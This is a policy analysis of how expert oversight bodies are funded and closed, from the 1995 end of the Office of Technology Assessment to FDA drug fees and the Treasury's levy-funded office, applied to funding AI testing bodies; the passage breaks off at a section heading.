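The board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party, and the office's director sat on it without a vote. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate every two years. The board chose the director for up to six years and could remove the director early. A separate council of ten outside experts, plus the heads of GAO and the Congressional Research Service, advised the board on request.

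The 1972 act let the office hire contractors and request information from any federal agency. It also barred the office from running laboratories, pilot plants or test facilities, so its staff worked from documents, interviews and other people's experiments.

### How a study ran

Most studies began with a request from the chair of a congressional committee, who could act alone or on behalf of other committee members. The board could also order a study, and the director could start one after consulting the board. An ordinary member of Congress had no right to request a study.

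A small team of permanent staff then ran the project. A staff of 143 could not include experts on every technology, so the office hired contractors for particular subjects and set up panels of outside advisers. Contractors joined early and helped to define the questions, so the office sometimes had to change their contracts halfway through. In 1979 senators asked why so many contracts had run late or over budget, and the office blamed these changes.

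Outside experts reviewed the draft, and the board confirmed that the project had followed the office's rules. The published report, usually 100 to 300 pages long, described several policy options and the likely effects of each. The office chose not to recommend one because members of Congress wanted help with a decision without being told what to decide, and because a recommendation would have pleased one party and annoyed the other.

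A full study often took 18 months or more, but committees could sometimes get help sooner because staff also testified, gave briefings and wrote shorter background papers while a study was under way. Over its lifetime the office produced about 750 documents of all kinds, or about 34 a year. Coates, in *Can The Office Of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?*, counts nearly 800.

### The closure

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994, taking the House for the first time in 40 years. They had campaigned on balancing the federal budget and wanted to start with Congress's own spending. They planned early on to close the office. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, a 1995 article, quotes the Senate Republican Policy Committee's view that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of the office's duties.

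The office's money came from the yearly bill that funds Congress and its support agencies. Connie Mack, the Florida Republican in charge of that bill in the Senate, held a hearing on May 26, 1995. Republicans Charles Grassley and Orrin Hatch and Democrat Edward Kennedy spoke up for the office, but Mack did not change his mind.

House appropriators left the office out of their fiscal 1996 bill, so its supporters had to add the money back on the floor. Vic Fazio, a California Democrat, proposed doing so. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, offered a cheaper version that would give the office $15 million and move it into the Congressional Research Service. The table shows the votes that followed.

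| Date (1995) | Chamber | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 21 | House | Change Fazio's proposal to Houghton's version | Passed, 228–201 |
| June 21 | House | Add Houghton's version to the bill | Failed, 213–214 (later annulled) |
| June 22 | House | The same question again | Passed, 220–204 |
| July 20 | Senate | Set aside a similar rescue plan | Passed, 54–45 |
| September 6 | House | Final text of the whole bill | Passed, 305–101 |
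| September 22 | Senate | Final text of the whole bill | Passed, 94–4 |

The one-vote defeat on June 21 caused an uproar. Democrats accused the Republican leaders of ending the vote while two Democrats were still trying to cast theirs, according to AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995), from the American Institute of Physics. Dick Armey, the Republican majority leader, defended the count but agreed the next day to annul it, partly because some of his own members felt cheated. The office won the second vote by 16. (The Congressional Research Service's history says that Houghton's amendment failed, but the Senate committee's report from that July also describes the House as having adopted it.)

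The Senate committee voted to close the office anyway. On the Senate floor, Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat, proposed giving the office $15 million and merging it with GAO and the Government Printing Office by 2002. Two Republicans, Hatch and Ted Stevens of Alaska, cosponsored the proposal. It lost by nine votes, so five senators could have reversed the result by switching sides.

A conference committee from both chambers then had to agree on one text. AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA* (1995) predicted trouble for the office because all but one of the likely Republican negotiators had voted against it. On July 27 the committee agreed to close the office. After that, members of Congress could only accept or reject the bill as a whole. Few were willing to vote down Congress's entire budget to save one small agency, and Houghton himself voted for the final text.

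The office closed on September 29, 1995, the last working day of the fiscal year. Four days later, President Bill Clinton vetoed Congress's annual funding bill. He objected to Congress funding itself for a full year while most other agencies had only temporary funding, not to the office's closure. Congress passed an identical bill, and Clinton signed it on November 19.

The U.S. Congress's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995) provided $3,615,000 for an "orderly closure" and let the office keep using $2.5 million from the year before. Apart from severance, the money could pay no more than 17 employees. The act put the office's computers, library and files under the control of the Architect of the Capitol, who looks after Congress's buildings. It did not repeal the 1972 law, so the office still exists in law, with a board, a director and the power to request information from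 every federal agency.

### A symbolic saving

Ron Packard, the California Republican in charge of the House bill, listed the closure as "a $22 million savings" in the Congressional Record (1995). After the costs of closing the office, the saving in the first year was about $18 million. The House's plan to keep the office at $15 million would have saved $7 million a year, so closing it saved only $15 million a year more. The federal deficit that year was about $164 billion.

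Negotiators could have kept the Office of Technology Assessment at its full $22 million and still finished more than $90 million under Congress's own spending target. The House bill was $26 million below the target before anyone added money for the office, and the final bill was $114.7 million below. Negotiators also gave an extra $1.1 million and 13 posts to the Congressional Budget Office, which the new majority had asked to estimate the costs that federal laws impose on states.

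Republican leaders were fairly open about the symbolism of closing OTA. Packard said that Congress should cut its own budget before anyone else's. Bob Dole, the Senate majority leader, told colleagues that the closure had not been easy for many of them but showed that "we are sincere about a balanced budget" (Congressional Record, 1995). Closing a whole agency was a stronger symbol than the 15 percent cut to GAO, a much larger agency, which lost $75 million that year.

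M. Granger Morgan, an engineer who had worked at the office, reached much the same conclusion at the time. He wrote that the office was small and "got lost in the dust of the political stampede" to shrink Congress. The push to shrink Congress explains why the new majority wanted to close something, but not fully why it chose this office, since Congress had other small agencies.

### Slow reports and duplicated work

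Both critics and supporters complained that the office was too slow. Robert Walker, a Republican who chaired the House Science Committee in 1995, later wrote that reports often arrived well after Congress had made the decision. An 18-month study took three-quarters of a two-year Congress, so the committee chair who requested it might be gone by the time it was finished.

The House Appropriations Committee suggested the National Academy of Sciences as a substitute for the office, although the Academy was no faster. Its studies took 18 months on average, after six to nine months to arrange a contract. Slowness was therefore probably not the committee's main objection to the office. The office's delays more likely weakened it by making its reports less useful to the people who later had to defend it.

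Packard's official reason was that the Congressional Research Service and GAO could do the same work, though he said the office had done "a good job". The Senate committee disagreed about the Research Service, because it worked so differently from the office that a merger would harm the Service. Later events support the committee. Congress's requests to the National Academies rose from about 22 in a typical two-year Congress to 59 in 1997–98, then fell back within four years. GAO did not publish a technology assessment until 2002. No other body took over the office's work on a similar scale.

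### Resentment over missile defense

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shield the United States from nuclear missiles. Critics called the plan Star Wars. The next year the office published a study by the physicist Ashton Carter, who later became defense secretary. Carter doubted that the shield would work. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused the office of trying to discredit the plan and of revealing sensitive information. The office's director asked three analysts to review the study, and they told him not to withdraw it, though Heritage described the analysts as unsympathetic to missile defense.

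The anger lasted, and in 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called the office's work on missile defense "pernicious and distorted". Morgan later said in Duffany's article that this work was part of the reason the office got into trouble. According to a magazine article that Duffany quotes, Newt Gingrich, the Speaker of the House in 1995, particularly despised the office.

But Carter's study was 11 years old by the time Congress closed the office, and Republicans had controlled the Senate for the first two and a half of those years without cutting off its funding. One of the office's defenders in 1995 was Curt Weldon, a Pennsylvania Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on military research and was one of the strongest supporters of missile defense in Congress. Even the Heritage paper praised the office's quality controls and agreed that Congress needed its own analysis. The office probably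 lost some goodwill over the quarrel, particularly among conservatives, but the quarrel can't have been enough to close it.

In 1979, the Democratic senator who ran the office's budget told its leaders that he kept hearing that their reports were mediocre and ended up in a warehouse. In 1980, the reporter Donald Lambro wrote that the office's studies followed Kennedy's interests and always matched his views. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* found that critics in 1995 sounded much like those of the late 1960s. The office had faced nearly all of these complaints for 15 years or more, so they do not explain why it closed in 1995, when the new factor was the majority in Congress.

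### Too few members who relied on it

The political scientist Bruce Bimber wrote the best-known study of the office, *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996). He argued that the office had learned to survive by staying neutral, which protected it for most of its existence. A president's advisers have one boss and are tempted to tell him what he wants to hear, but an agency of Congress serves many committees under rival leaders and makes enemies if it takes a side.

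It also meant that no group owed the office much. This was made worse by the rules for requesting studies, a right that belonged mainly to committee chairs, because Democrats had held every chair in the House for 40 years. The Republicans who took over the committees in January 1995 had never been able to order a study on their own authority. More than 70 House Republicans were in their first term and had probably never read one. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House did not formally appoint its members of the board that year.

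However, a Republican House did vote to save the office when it considered that question alone. The office lacked enough supporters where they mattered most, in the leadership of both chambers and the small group that wrote the final bill.

The most convincing account combines these reasons. The new majority wanted a visible cut to Congress's own budget, and the office was an easy choice because it was small and the new leaders neither used it nor fully trusted it. Its slowness and the old fight over missile defense weakened the case for keeping it.

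### What a longer budget would have changed

Annual funding made the office easy to close. To repeal the 1972 act, the majority would have had to pass a separate bill abolishing the office, and the House vote on June 22 suggests that such a bill might have failed. Under the yearly process, the majority only had to leave the office's line out of the spending bill. Supporters then had to win at every later stage to restore the money, and they lost at two.

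If Congress had funded the office two years at a time, it might have stayed open until September 1996. Republicans kept both chambers that November, so the office would probably have closed soon afterward. Congress could also have canceled the second year's money, as it had already canceled $0.7 million of the 1995 budget.

An extra year of funding might have helped the office a little. The new Republican chairs could have requested their own studies and received at least some briefings, and the pressure for symbolic cuts might have eased once Congress had made a few. But if a majority is determined to close an office, a longer budget only delays the closure. To survive, the office needed more senior Republicans who valued its work.

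### Attempts to bring the office back

Because the 1972 act is still law, Congress could reopen the office by funding it. Congress would then have to appoint a new board, and the board would have to find a director, staff and office space. Supporters have tried many times to secure the funding.

| Year | Proposal | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 and 2003 | Bills by Rush Holt, a New Jersey Democrat | $20 million a year | No vote |
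| 2007 | Part of an energy bill by Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican | $25 million a year | No vote |
| 2011 and 2014 | Holt's amendments to spending bills | $2.5 million | House rejected both |
| 2016 | Amendment by Mark Takano, a California Democrat | $2.5 million | House rejected it, 179–223 |
| 2017 | Takano's amendment | $2.5 million | House rejected it |
| 2019 | House spending bill for fiscal 2020 | $6 million | Passed the House; the final law left it out |
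| 2025 | Letter from 34 House Democrats | $6 million | No money followed |

Takano tried again in June 2018 and lost. Nextgov's *Congress Says It Doesn’t Need a Tech Advisory Office* (2018) reports that the Republicans of 1995 had considered the office's work redundant. Takano has also introduced a bill to rename the office and let any member request a study, which would address one of its old weaknesses. The bill had 51 cosponsors, including one Republican, in the Congress that began in 2019. Later versions had 31 and then 11, all Democrats.

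Distrust seems to explain the failure to revive the office better than cost does. Holt cut his request from $20 million to $2.5 million, a trivial sum for Congress, and still lost. A 2004 article in *The New Atlantis* said Republicans opposed reviving the office mainly because they believed it had been biased. The R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress* also reports lingering doubts among conservatives, although the institute favors free markets and has argued for a revival. The charge of bias may therefore have been more important in preventing the office's revival than in causing its closure.

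In 2018 Congress ordered an outside review of whether it needed a new body to advise it on science and technology. The National Academy of Public Administration (2019), a nonprofit that advises on government management, found that Congress needed more expertise but had fewer people to absorb it, since committee staff had fallen by 38 percent between 1981 and 2015. It recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service and creating a small office under a science adviser to Congress.

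The reviewers did not assess whether to reopen the old office, though many members had hoped they would. Michael McCord, who served on the panel, told the House Science Committee that reopening it would not be a terrible idea. But he said Congress had chosen not to do so for 25 years, and he doubted that support would last. This is a fair point about politics, though he was using Congress's past reluctance as a reason to keep the office closed.

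### The team at GAO

Congress has built up GAO instead, slowly at first. In 2001 it told the agency to spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment, which became a report on using fingerprints and other biometrics at the border. GAO published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and April 2020, fewer than one a year.

In January 2019 GAO set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team with 49 people and planned to expand it to as many as 140. *The Return of Science and Technology Assessment for Congress*, published in Issues in Science and Technology during the team's early years, counts 94 staff. The team's current size is unclear, but its output has grown. By September 2025 it had published close to 40 assessments, or about six a year, along with two-page explainers on subjects such as AI agents.

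This work is safer at GAO in some ways. GAO had about 3,250 employees in fiscal 2019, and most members of Congress value its audits, so nobody is likely to close the whole agency to make a point. The technology team also has no separate line in the spending bill for an opponent to strike out. But it has no law of its own, only guidance from Congress in committee reports, and the head of GAO could shrink it to protect the audits.

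A 2025 House bill would have cut GAO's fiscal 2026 budget by almost half, and the agency's head, Gene Dodaro, warned that he would have to curtail its science and technology work. Congress ultimately kept the budget roughly level. Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute would like an independent office with its own budget line, but he told Duffany that he found it hard to imagine one in the current climate. Such an office would give technology assessment more independence, but it would also bring back the separate budget line that made the old office so easy to remove.

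### The Administrative Conference

Congress has reopened the Administrative Conference of the United States, which it also stopped funding in 1995. The conference studies how federal agencies make rules and decide cases, and it recommends improvements. As with the technology office, Congress ended its funding without repealing the law that created it.

Congress renewed the authorization of the Administrative Conference of the United States in 2004, after Supreme Court justices Antonin Scalia and Stephen Breyer testified together in its favor. Their joint support carried weight because they often disagreed and Scalia had once led the conference. Still, the conference had no money until 2009, when it restarted with an appropriation of $1.5 million. By fiscal 2019 it was receiving $3.1 million a year.

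The conference's low budget must have helped, but by 2011 the technology office's supporters were asking for only $2.5 million. Conservatives' trust in the conference probably mattered more. It dealt with administrative procedure, which few voters feel strongly about, and it had never told a president that a weapon he favored would not work.

The conference could also resume its old work after 14 years because administrative law changes slowly. An AI testing body that closed for even two years could not, because its tests would be out of date, its staff would be working elsewhere and its agreements with developers would have lapsed.

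### Comparison with AI testing bodies

The technology office wrote reports for legislators and did no testing. If late funding had delayed one of its 18-month studies by six weeks, the committee would have received the report slightly later, and Holt argued in 2006 that many of the office's reports were still useful. A testing body that loses six weeks, however, may miss the whole period in which a developer lets outsiders examine an unreleased model. The office's history therefore offers little evidence about whether late funding delays tests, but it is more useful for understanding how an expert body loses all its funding.

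Both kinds of body depend on a few powerful readers. The office relied on committee chairs and lost most of them in one election. The US center relies on the Commerce secretary and the White House, and the UK institute relies on the prime minister and a handful of ministers. The center and the institute have each survived a change of party in government, unlike the technology office in 1995.

Findings that embarrass a government are also a risk for both, and probably a greater one for testers. Carter's study criticized a plan that was decades from completion. But an AI evaluation can show that a product already on sale helps people break into computer networks, at a time when its maker has friends in government and the president wants the industry to grow faster.

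The technology office belonged to Congress, and only Congress could close it. The US center, by contrast, is at greater risk from a hostile Commerce secretary than from a hostile member of Congress. The bills to write the center into law would protect it from the secretary, but Congress could still stop funding it without repealing the law, as it did with the technology office.

Supporters of the Office of Technology Assessment fought for it in public. They forced four recorded votes on its future, won two and had a defeat annulled. If NIST's leaders decided to spend the center's $11.0 million on something else, there might be no vote, and outsiders might learn of it only from the next year's budget documents.

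## Paying for public review through industry fees and levies

Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment by leaving its funding out of one spending bill. It is harder to close a body this way if it collects money from the industry it oversees. The US Food and Drug Administration has charged drug companies fees since the 1990s, and a levy on large financial firms funds the Treasury's Office of Financial Research. Some campaigners and lawmakers want AI developers to pay for public oversight in a similar way.

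### The 1992 deal on drug review

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States sends its trial results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and waits for approval. In 1991 the wait averaged 33 months, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The FDA had too few reviewers, and companies lost sales while they waited. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies agreed to pay fees, and the FDA agreed to hire more reviewers and try to meet deadlines for its reviews.

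The FDA's first review deadlines were 12 months for a standard drug and 6 months for a priority one. In 1997 Congress shortened the standard review to 10 months, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). The FDA promises to decide 90 percent of applications on time. No law requires this, but the agency's authority to collect fees expires every five years, and it negotiates new goals with the industry before each renewal. Repeatedly missing deadlines would weaken its position in those talks.

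By 2001 the average review took 19 months. Staffing grew even more than review times fell. In fiscal 1992 the FDA had the equivalent of about 1,300 full-time employees working on drug review. In fiscal 2025 it had 5,153, according to FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. Drug review cost $1.76 billion that year, and fees covered 77 percent.

In fiscal 2025, drug companies paid the FDA about $4.3 million for each application with clinical data and an annual fee of about $404,000 for each of 2,781 products already on the market. The application fee rose 8.6 percent the following year, to about $4.7 million, according to Lachman Consultants' *FY 2026 PDUFA Fees* (2025).

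The fees probably sped up reviews by paying for more staff. In a 2003 *Health Affairs* paper, the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and three colleagues found that approval times fell as staff numbers rose, and that it made little difference whether fees or appropriations paid for the staff. If that also holds for AI testing, a bigger appropriation would speed up reviews as much as a fee, provided Congress was willing to pass one.

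### Fees that still need a yearly law

Even with drug fees, the FDA still depends on the yearly budget. It must meet three conditions every year before it can collect and spend the fees.

1. Congress has to give the whole agency at least as much for salaries and expenses as in fiscal 1997, adjusted for inflation. In fiscal 2025 the minimum was $1.59 billion, and the agency received $3.52 billion.
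2. That year's appropriations law has to state how much the FDA may collect in fees.
3. The FDA has to spend at least as much taxpayers' money on drug review as in fiscal 1997, again adjusted for inflation. The minimum was $288 million, and it spent $399 million.

The first and third conditions stop Congress from using fees to replace public money, as American Action Forum's *Prescription Drug User Fee Agreement* explains. An AI testing fee would need a similar rule. Otherwise, Congress could withdraw the US center's $11.0 million once fee income arrived, and the center would gain much less than its supporters expected.

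The second condition makes the fees depend on when Congress acts. For fiscal 2025, the necessary law was the same full-year continuing resolution that funded NIST, and it took effect on March 15. It repeated the previous year's figure of $1,422 million, although the FDA aimed to collect $1,479 million. However, it also let the agency spend anything it collected above the stated figure.

Earlier appropriations laws lacked that wording. The FDA collected more in drug fees than those laws allowed, so it still holds $78.9 million from those years that it can't spend.

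Fees also don't guarantee that an agency will fill its posts. The FDA carried over $414 million in fees from fiscal 2025, $117 million more than it had carried over from fiscal 2024. Its main drug center had filled only one of the four new reviewer posts that a workload adjustment to the fees was meant to fund. In spring 2025, the health department had announced plans to cut about 3,500 FDA jobs. It promised to spare drug reviewers, and total staff time on drug review rose by about 3 percent over the year.

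### Shutdowns and renewals

Unspent fees are most useful in a shutdown. The drug fee law requires the FDA to keep a reserve that covers roughly 10 to 14 weeks of operations. On September 30, 2025, the day before the longest shutdown began, the reserve covered about 11.5 weeks. The shutdown lasted six weeks, so the agency had enough money to continue reviewing applications it had already received.

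During the shutdown, the FDA could not accept new applications that required a fee, because Congress had not yet passed a law letting it collect fees for the new year. The same thing happened in the 35-day shutdown of 2018–19. Drug companies can usually tolerate this, since a six-week delay is small compared with a ten-month review. It would be much worse for AI testers, because each unreleased model is like a new application. A fee modeled on the drug law would let testers finish existing work during a shutdown but not start on unreleased models, which matter most.

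The fees also depend on Congress renewing them every five years, which it may do late or not at all. The latest renewal became law on September 30, 2022, the last day of the old agreement, according to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025*. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Collects ‘Majority’ Of PDUFA Program Fees After Payment Plea* reports that the FDA had to draw on its reserves and plead with companies to pay quickly. By November 10 enough had paid to avert a crisis. The current agreement expires on September 30, 2027, and BIO (2026), a biotechnology industry group, points out that the FDA will lose the power to collect the fees if Congress doesn't renew it.

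Congress has renewed the law every time so far, with support from an industry that wants prompt decisions. AI developers would have less reason to lobby for a testing fee. A drug company can't sell its product without the FDA's approval, but an American developer can release a model that no government has tested.

### Deadlines and drug safety

Deadlines can also make reviewers rush. In a 2008 *New England Journal of Medicine* article, Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied the approval times of all the drugs with a new active ingredient that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. After the 1992 law, the agency began making many of its approvals in the last weeks before a deadline.

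The researchers then compared the later safety records of drugs that the FDA had approved in the two months before a deadline with those of drugs it had approved at other times. The table gives the odds ratios, where 1 would mean that both groups had the same odds of a problem.

| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal from the market for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
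| New "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Maker stops selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are very wide because few drugs leave the market for safety reasons. The data fit a small effect almost as well as a huge one. Carpenter interprets the results cautiously, saying that approving so many drugs right before a deadline "might lead to unintended consequences" for safety (Harvard News Office, 2008).

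The difficulty of the drugs probably doesn't fully explain this result, even if difficult drugs take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often. The comparison group included drugs that the FDA had approved after their deadlines. Those drugs were presumably at least as difficult, so they should have done badly too if difficulty were the whole explanation.

FDA staff disputed the study in the journal that July, saying that the data contained errors and that they could not reproduce the main results from the agency's own records. Carpenter and his colleagues published corrections but stood by their conclusion. A 2012 study led by Carpenter again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

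Any harm from the deadlines was probably small compared with the benefit of faster reviews. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2002 that safety problems had led to the withdrawal of about 3.1 percent of the drugs approved in the eight years before the fees and about 3.5 percent of those approved in the eight years after. Patients had also received useful drugs more than a year sooner.

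AI testers who run out of time before a launch give incomplete findings. Unlike drug reviewers, they don't have to decide whether to approve the product, but that would change if Congress made their approval a condition of release.

### The levy-funded office at the Treasury

The Office of Financial Research has a better funding arrangement than the FDA, at least in principle. Congress created it in 2010, after the financial crisis, to collect data on risks that bank regulators had missed. Large bank holding companies and certain other financial firms pay for it through levies, according to Brookings' *What is the Office of Financial Research?*.

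The Office of Financial Research's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027* states that the office needs no wording in the annual appropriations laws. The office collects the first levy for each fiscal year on September 15, so it starts the year on October 1 with enough money for six months of running costs. The levy is not completely protected, because automatic cuts under a 2011 law held back $5.4 million of the office's money in fiscal 2025, which it was due to get back the following year.

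Opponents of the office in Congress had to pass a law to get rid of it, unlike opponents of the Office of Technology Assessment, and they have failed. The House passed a bill in 2017 that would have abolished the office, but the Senate did not. Senator Ted Cruz proposed abolition in 2019, 2021 and 2023 without success. In 2025 House Republicans tried to cut off its funding through that year's large tax and spending bill, but the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong in the bill.

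Two Trump administrations cut it anyway. The table shows the number of staff.

| Date | Staff |
|---|---|
| Before the first cuts | 210 |
| End of fiscal 2018 | 152, with about 40 more posts to go |
| Fiscal 2021 | 111 |
| January 2025 | 205 |
| September 30, 2025 | 109 |
| Plan for fiscal 2026 and 2027 | 72 |

The 2021 and planned figures are full-time equivalents, and the others are head counts. Most of the head counts come from Kutler (2026), *U.S. Treasury's Office of Financial Research Faces Cuts*. In the first round of layoffs, managers told 40 people on August 8, 2018 that they would lose their jobs, according to Competition Policy International's *Trump Administration Shrinks Finance Watchdog*. The Biden administration slowly rebuilt the office.

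In the second round, about 30 percent of the staff accepted paid resignation during 2025. The Treasury gave staff formal notice on March 2, 2026, of layoffs that would take effect by mid-May. Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis* (2026) points out that the cuts do not reduce the federal deficit, because banks pay for the office.

The office did not run short of money in fiscal 2025, when it committed $100.5 million of the $180.1 million it had available. For fiscal 2026 it budgeted about $23.5 million for the one-time costs of shrinking, such as severance pay, an amount equal to most of what the administration wants to spend on the US center in a year. The office expects to collect $52.0 million from the banks in fiscal 2027, down from $94.2 million in fiscal 2025.

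The Treasury says the cuts are meant to improve efficiency, and Republicans have long argued that the office duplicates other agencies' work. One employee told Government Executive that the administration did not want anyone pointing out financial risks. Motives are hard to judge from outside, but the office has had no Senate-confirmed director since 2022, which must have made it easier to cut.

A levy therefore protected the Office of Financial Research from Congress but not from the department that housed it. The US center is vulnerable in the same way. Its worst troubles since 2025 came from the executive branch, and even with $28.0 million in levies, a Commerce secretary could still leave its posts empty. In January 2026, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, introduced a bill to set minimum budgets and staffing for the Office of Financial Research. A testing body that relied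 on a levy would need similar minimums in law.

### AI companies' credits for a British lab

AI companies have already promised up to £200 million in support for one public body, the AI Biosecurity Lab, which the British government announced on October 24, 2026, with £100 million of public money. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, as well as access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical help.

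The lab will be an independent nonprofit. Its first tasks are to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments, so OpenAI and Anthropic aren't paying for anyone to examine their models. The arrangement still shows what a testing body could expect if it relied on gifts from developers.

According to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026), company support will consist of resources and services, not cash grants. Credits can't pay a biologist's salary or build a secure room. Their value is also highest when calculated at the company's own prices, and supplying them may cost the company much less than £100 million.

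For AI testing, credits would pay for the cheapest part of the work. At the UK institute's median cost of $168 for a run by GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest cyber range, £100 million of credits would buy nearly 800,000 runs, but the institute did 12. It would rather have £10 million in cash, which could pay about 50 senior testers for a year.

Donated credits also leave the donor in control. A drug company can't withdraw its fee because it dislikes a reviewer's decision, but a company that donates credits can choose not to renew them. The biosecurity lab is less exposed to this pressure because it has £100 million of public money and more than one donor, and its findings are unlikely to embarrass either company often. A body that used OpenAI's credits while reporting on the dangers of OpenAI's models would be more exposed.

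### Proposals for compulsory payment

A compulsory charge would avoid some of these problems. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants strict limits on advanced AI, proposes turning the US center into a regulator that licenses developers. It would fund the center through fees on the companies it regulates, and cites the FDA as the model for this funding. The Obernolte-Trahan draft would also let the center charge fees. NIST already charges for technical services such as calibrating customers' instruments.

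New York has enacted a levy. Under its *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, large frontier developers will each pay a share of the costs of a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the office will receive reports of serious incidents and companies' summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and it will publish annual reports from 2028. These duties require lawyers and analysts more than people who can build a cyber range, so the office will probably cost much less than a testing body.

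### What a fee per model would raise

If Congress wanted fees to raise the $28.0 million that the administration has requested for the US center, and the center tested 20 models a year, it would have to charge $1.4 million per model. That is less than a third of the fee for a new drug application. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would cover only developers that spend at least $100 million a year on training models. For a developer that spends $100 million, one fee would equal 1.4 percent of its annual training spending.

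If the center tested fewer models, its income would fall but most of its costs would stay the same. Nearly all of the $1.4 million would go toward staff, test development and secure facilities, which the center has to pay for even in months when nobody releases a model. The table shows what would happen with fewer models.

| Paying models a year | Possible reason | Income at $1.4 million each | Fee needed to raise $28.0 million |
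|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | As planned | $28.0 million | $1.40 million |
| 17 | Frontier launches continue at the 2026 rate | $23.8 million | $1.65 million |
| 12 | Releases slow to one a month | $16.8 million | $2.33 million |
| 10 | Half of the models stay away | $14.0 million | $2.80 million |
| 5 | Most developers leave | $7.0 million | $5.60 million |

Voluntary testing would make the lower rows of the table likely. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, warns that developers can walk away from the US center at any time. They would have more reason to leave if the center charged $1.4 million, especially since the UK institute does not appear to charge. If the center raised its fee to make up for those who left, the remaining developers would have another reason to leave.

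The center's income could depend heavily on one company. Anthropic accounted for six of the 12 frontier launches between January and August 2026, and it has quarreled openly with the Trump administration. If it also accounted for half of the 20 paying models and refused to take part, the center would lose half its income.

Fees would also arrive unevenly. The five frontier launches between February 5 and February 19, 2026 would have brought in $7.0 million, but only one more came in the next eight weeks. If a test takes five months to build, a fee paid when a model launches comes too late to fund a test for that model.

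The FDA gets around this by aiming to raise 80 percent of its drug fees from the yearly charge on existing products and only 20 percent from applications. In fiscal 2024, application fees fell 25 percent short of the estimate, but the yearly charges came in higher than expected, so the total was only 0.12 percent below target.

On the same split, the US center would raise $22.4 million from yearly levies and $5.6 million from model fees. Five large developers would each pay about $4.5 million a year, plus $280,000 per model. If the number of models halved, the center would lose $2.8 million, or 10 percent of its income, compared with half if it relied on model fees alone. The levy would have to be compulsory, because a developer that opted out would save more than $4 million a year.

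### Independence from the companies that pay

When Congress passed the drug fee law, critics objected that it would make the FDA too dependent on the companies it regulates. The law partly addresses this objection. A formula sets the fees, companies pay when they apply regardless of the decision, and the FDA pools the money, so no reviewer's salary depends on pleasing a particular company. The agency can also spend the pooled money on work that no applicant would choose to fund.

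Pooling fees would be just as important for AI. Most of the US center's reports cover models from Chinese developers, who are unlikely to pay an American testing fee, so American developers would have to cover the cost. They might not mind, since the reports have tended to show Chinese models lagging behind theirs, but the public would then have reason to ask whether the companies paying for the tests had chosen which models were tested.

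Industry funding would work less well with so few payers. The FDA collected yearly charges on 2,781 drug products in fiscal 2025. If five developers shared a levy, each would provide about a fifth of the money, so a lawsuit or late payment by one of them would immediately affect the center's budget. A reserve covering several months of spending would help the center keep operating in the meantime. So would a guaranteed public share, like the minimum that the FDA has to spend from appropriations.

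The industry's part in the talks held every five years may be the bigger danger for drug review. Companies can't buy a particular decision, but they can ask for faster reviews and more meetings, and the FDA knows that its fees depend on an agreement. Congress could reduce this influence by making an AI levy permanent and leaving developers out of any negotiation over how testers work. It would then need another way to make sure the center works promptly.

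The conflict of interest is much greater when developers pick and pay private auditors, which the FRONTIER Act would allow. Sexton warns that badly designed rules could turn such auditors into rubber stamps. ARI proposes that government staff do all the examinations at first. Private auditors could join once there were enough good ones, and in the final phase the developer would choose one auditor for each type of risk and the government would assign another. The government would always do some of the examinations itself, partly so that it could check the private results against its own.

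Developers that paid for testing would also expect something in return, most likely a guaranteed completion date. Carpenter's findings are a reason to be careful with such guarantees. A fee law could instead give testers a minimum period before release, such as the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice. Developers would probably oppose a fixed wait much more strongly than the fee, because delaying a leading model by a month could cost them far more than $1.4 million.

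## Advance money, trust funds and endowments

Fees protect a testing body only as long as companies keep paying them. A government can instead promise money several years ahead, or put it in a trust fund that needs no yearly vote. It can also give the body an endowment, a sum whose investment returns pay for the work. The table lists four bodies that governments have funded in these ways.

| Body | Protected money | Mainly protected from | Result so far |
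|---|---|---|---|
| Corporation for Public Broadcasting (US) | $535 million a year, approved two years ahead | Late budgets and political pressure over programs | Congress canceled it in July 2025 |
| Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (US) | Trust fund set for ten years, then for ten more | The yearly spending bills | In place until September 2029 |
| Advanced Research and Invention Agency (UK) | £800 million over five years, then £1.22 billion over four | Abolition by ministers | Budget due to double by 2030 |
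| Sitra (Finland) | Endowment worth €1,040 million at the end of 2025 | The state budget and ministers | In place since 1967 |

### The Corporation for Public Broadcasting

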